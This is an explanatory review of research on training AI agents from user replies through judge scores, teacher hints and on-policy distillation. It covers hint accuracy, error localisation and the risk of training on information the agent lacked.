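*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced the every-step method that Yeo and colleagues used for comparison. A judge model reads each reply from the user and scores the agent's previous step as good, bad or neutral. If it finds a usable correction in the reply, it also writes a hint. A message such as "thanks, looks good" produces only a score.

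In simulations, a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher shared one agent, and each had an unstated preference, such as detailed grading. The agent needed an average of 10.3 sessions to learn a preference from scores and hints together, 14.1 from scores alone and 29.7 from hints alone. Hints carry more information than scores, but few replies contain one.

Poor hints can cancel the benefit of using hints. With a larger model, the agent needed about 12.5 sessions when the system chose carefully among several hints, 16.1 when it chose at random, and 15.8 when it used only scores. The system chose the hint that left the most overlap between the teacher's likeliest tokens and the student's. This kept training stable but didn't check whether the hint was accurate. A hint that misread the complaint and required a small change could be chosen over an accurate one that required a large change.

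### When the hint misreads the cause

The KL loss has the same limitation, because it measures how far the student is from the teacher, not whether the teacher is right. Suppose a coding agent edits a settings file and the user undoes the change because a colleague is working on that file. If the hint is "Don't edit settings files", training will move the model towards that rule as readily as towards a correct one. The loss will fall even though the model will avoid settings files in projects where it should edit them.

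How often a hint addresses the right step depends on the kind of error. A separate model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged that 90.7% of the steps Yeo and colleagues' system chose were relevant to the failure. When GPT-5.4-mini identified faulty steps independently, its choices matched 85.4% of the system's for explicit errors, such as a failed tool call, but only 57.4% for mistakes in reasoning or in keeping track of the task.

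Errors inside a long chain of reasoning are harder to find. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) asked models to quote the mistakes in wrong solutions to logic and maths problems, and gave them a correct solution for comparison. GPT-5.2 quoted something within five sentences of a real error in 57–67% of solutions. A model with 1.7 billion parameters did so in 18–21% of its own solutions. When the small model acted as the teacher, its own critiques shifted its probabilities at the errors about a quarter as strongly as GPT-5.2's critiques did.

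Correction that starts too late can make matters worse. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a stronger teacher model continued a student's wrong solutions from various points. On problems it could usually solve, the teacher succeeded 82% of the time from the beginning but only 29% from the latest point, where 35% of its continuations ended in the student's wrong answer. Yet when asked to list errors in the student's work, the teacher was right about 73–81% of the errors it listed. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) likewise found evidence that training on what a teacher does after an uncorrected mistake can reinforce the mistake.

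Other experiments suggest that a hint's content sometimes hardly matters. In *How Much Does the Hint Matter?*, Yu and Gorlla (2026) trained a model on financial problems with hints at its first wrong step. Accuracy rose from 69.2% to 72.2% with specific hints, and to 72.5% when every hint was just "Your mistake is conceptual". Yu and Gorlla suggest that the model had already learned the accounting rules but had not applied the right one, so a prompt to reconsider at the right place was enough. They contrast this with Yeo and colleagues' tasks, where hints often supplied facts the model lacked, such as the new name of a service. On those tasks, hints from a larger model raised success on function calling from 41.9% to 48.6%.

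Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, showed the teacher a solution to a different maths problem. The largest model they trained rose from 28.5% to 55.8% on one competition test, compared with 45.0% when the teacher saw the solution to the right problem. But showing the teacher physics solutions significantly reduced accuracy. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) also found that students improved about as much when trained only on attempts where the teacher's signals were noisy.

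A better test score after training therefore doesn't show that the hints identified the right causes. These results also come from problems with one correct answer, which the model may be able to reach once something makes it reconsider. A vague hint is less likely to work for a user's preference. Given only "The user was unhappy," the teacher can't determine whether the email should have been more formal or less.

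Even an accurate hint can train the wrong behavior if the output was rejected because the model lacked context. Suppose the hint about the settings file is "A colleague is editing this file", and this is true. The teacher has that information and leaves the file alone. The student is trained to do the same without the information, so it may also leave the file alone when no colleague is editing it. A reminder of the available tools doesn't have this problem if the list was already in the model's context and the model failed to use it.

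Before training on a hint, a developer can therefore check whether the model had the hint's information at that step or could have looked it up. If the project's records showed that the colleague had the file open, training should correct the earlier step where the agent failed to check the records. If only the user knew, the agent should remember the fact for the rest of that task, but training should not change its general habits.
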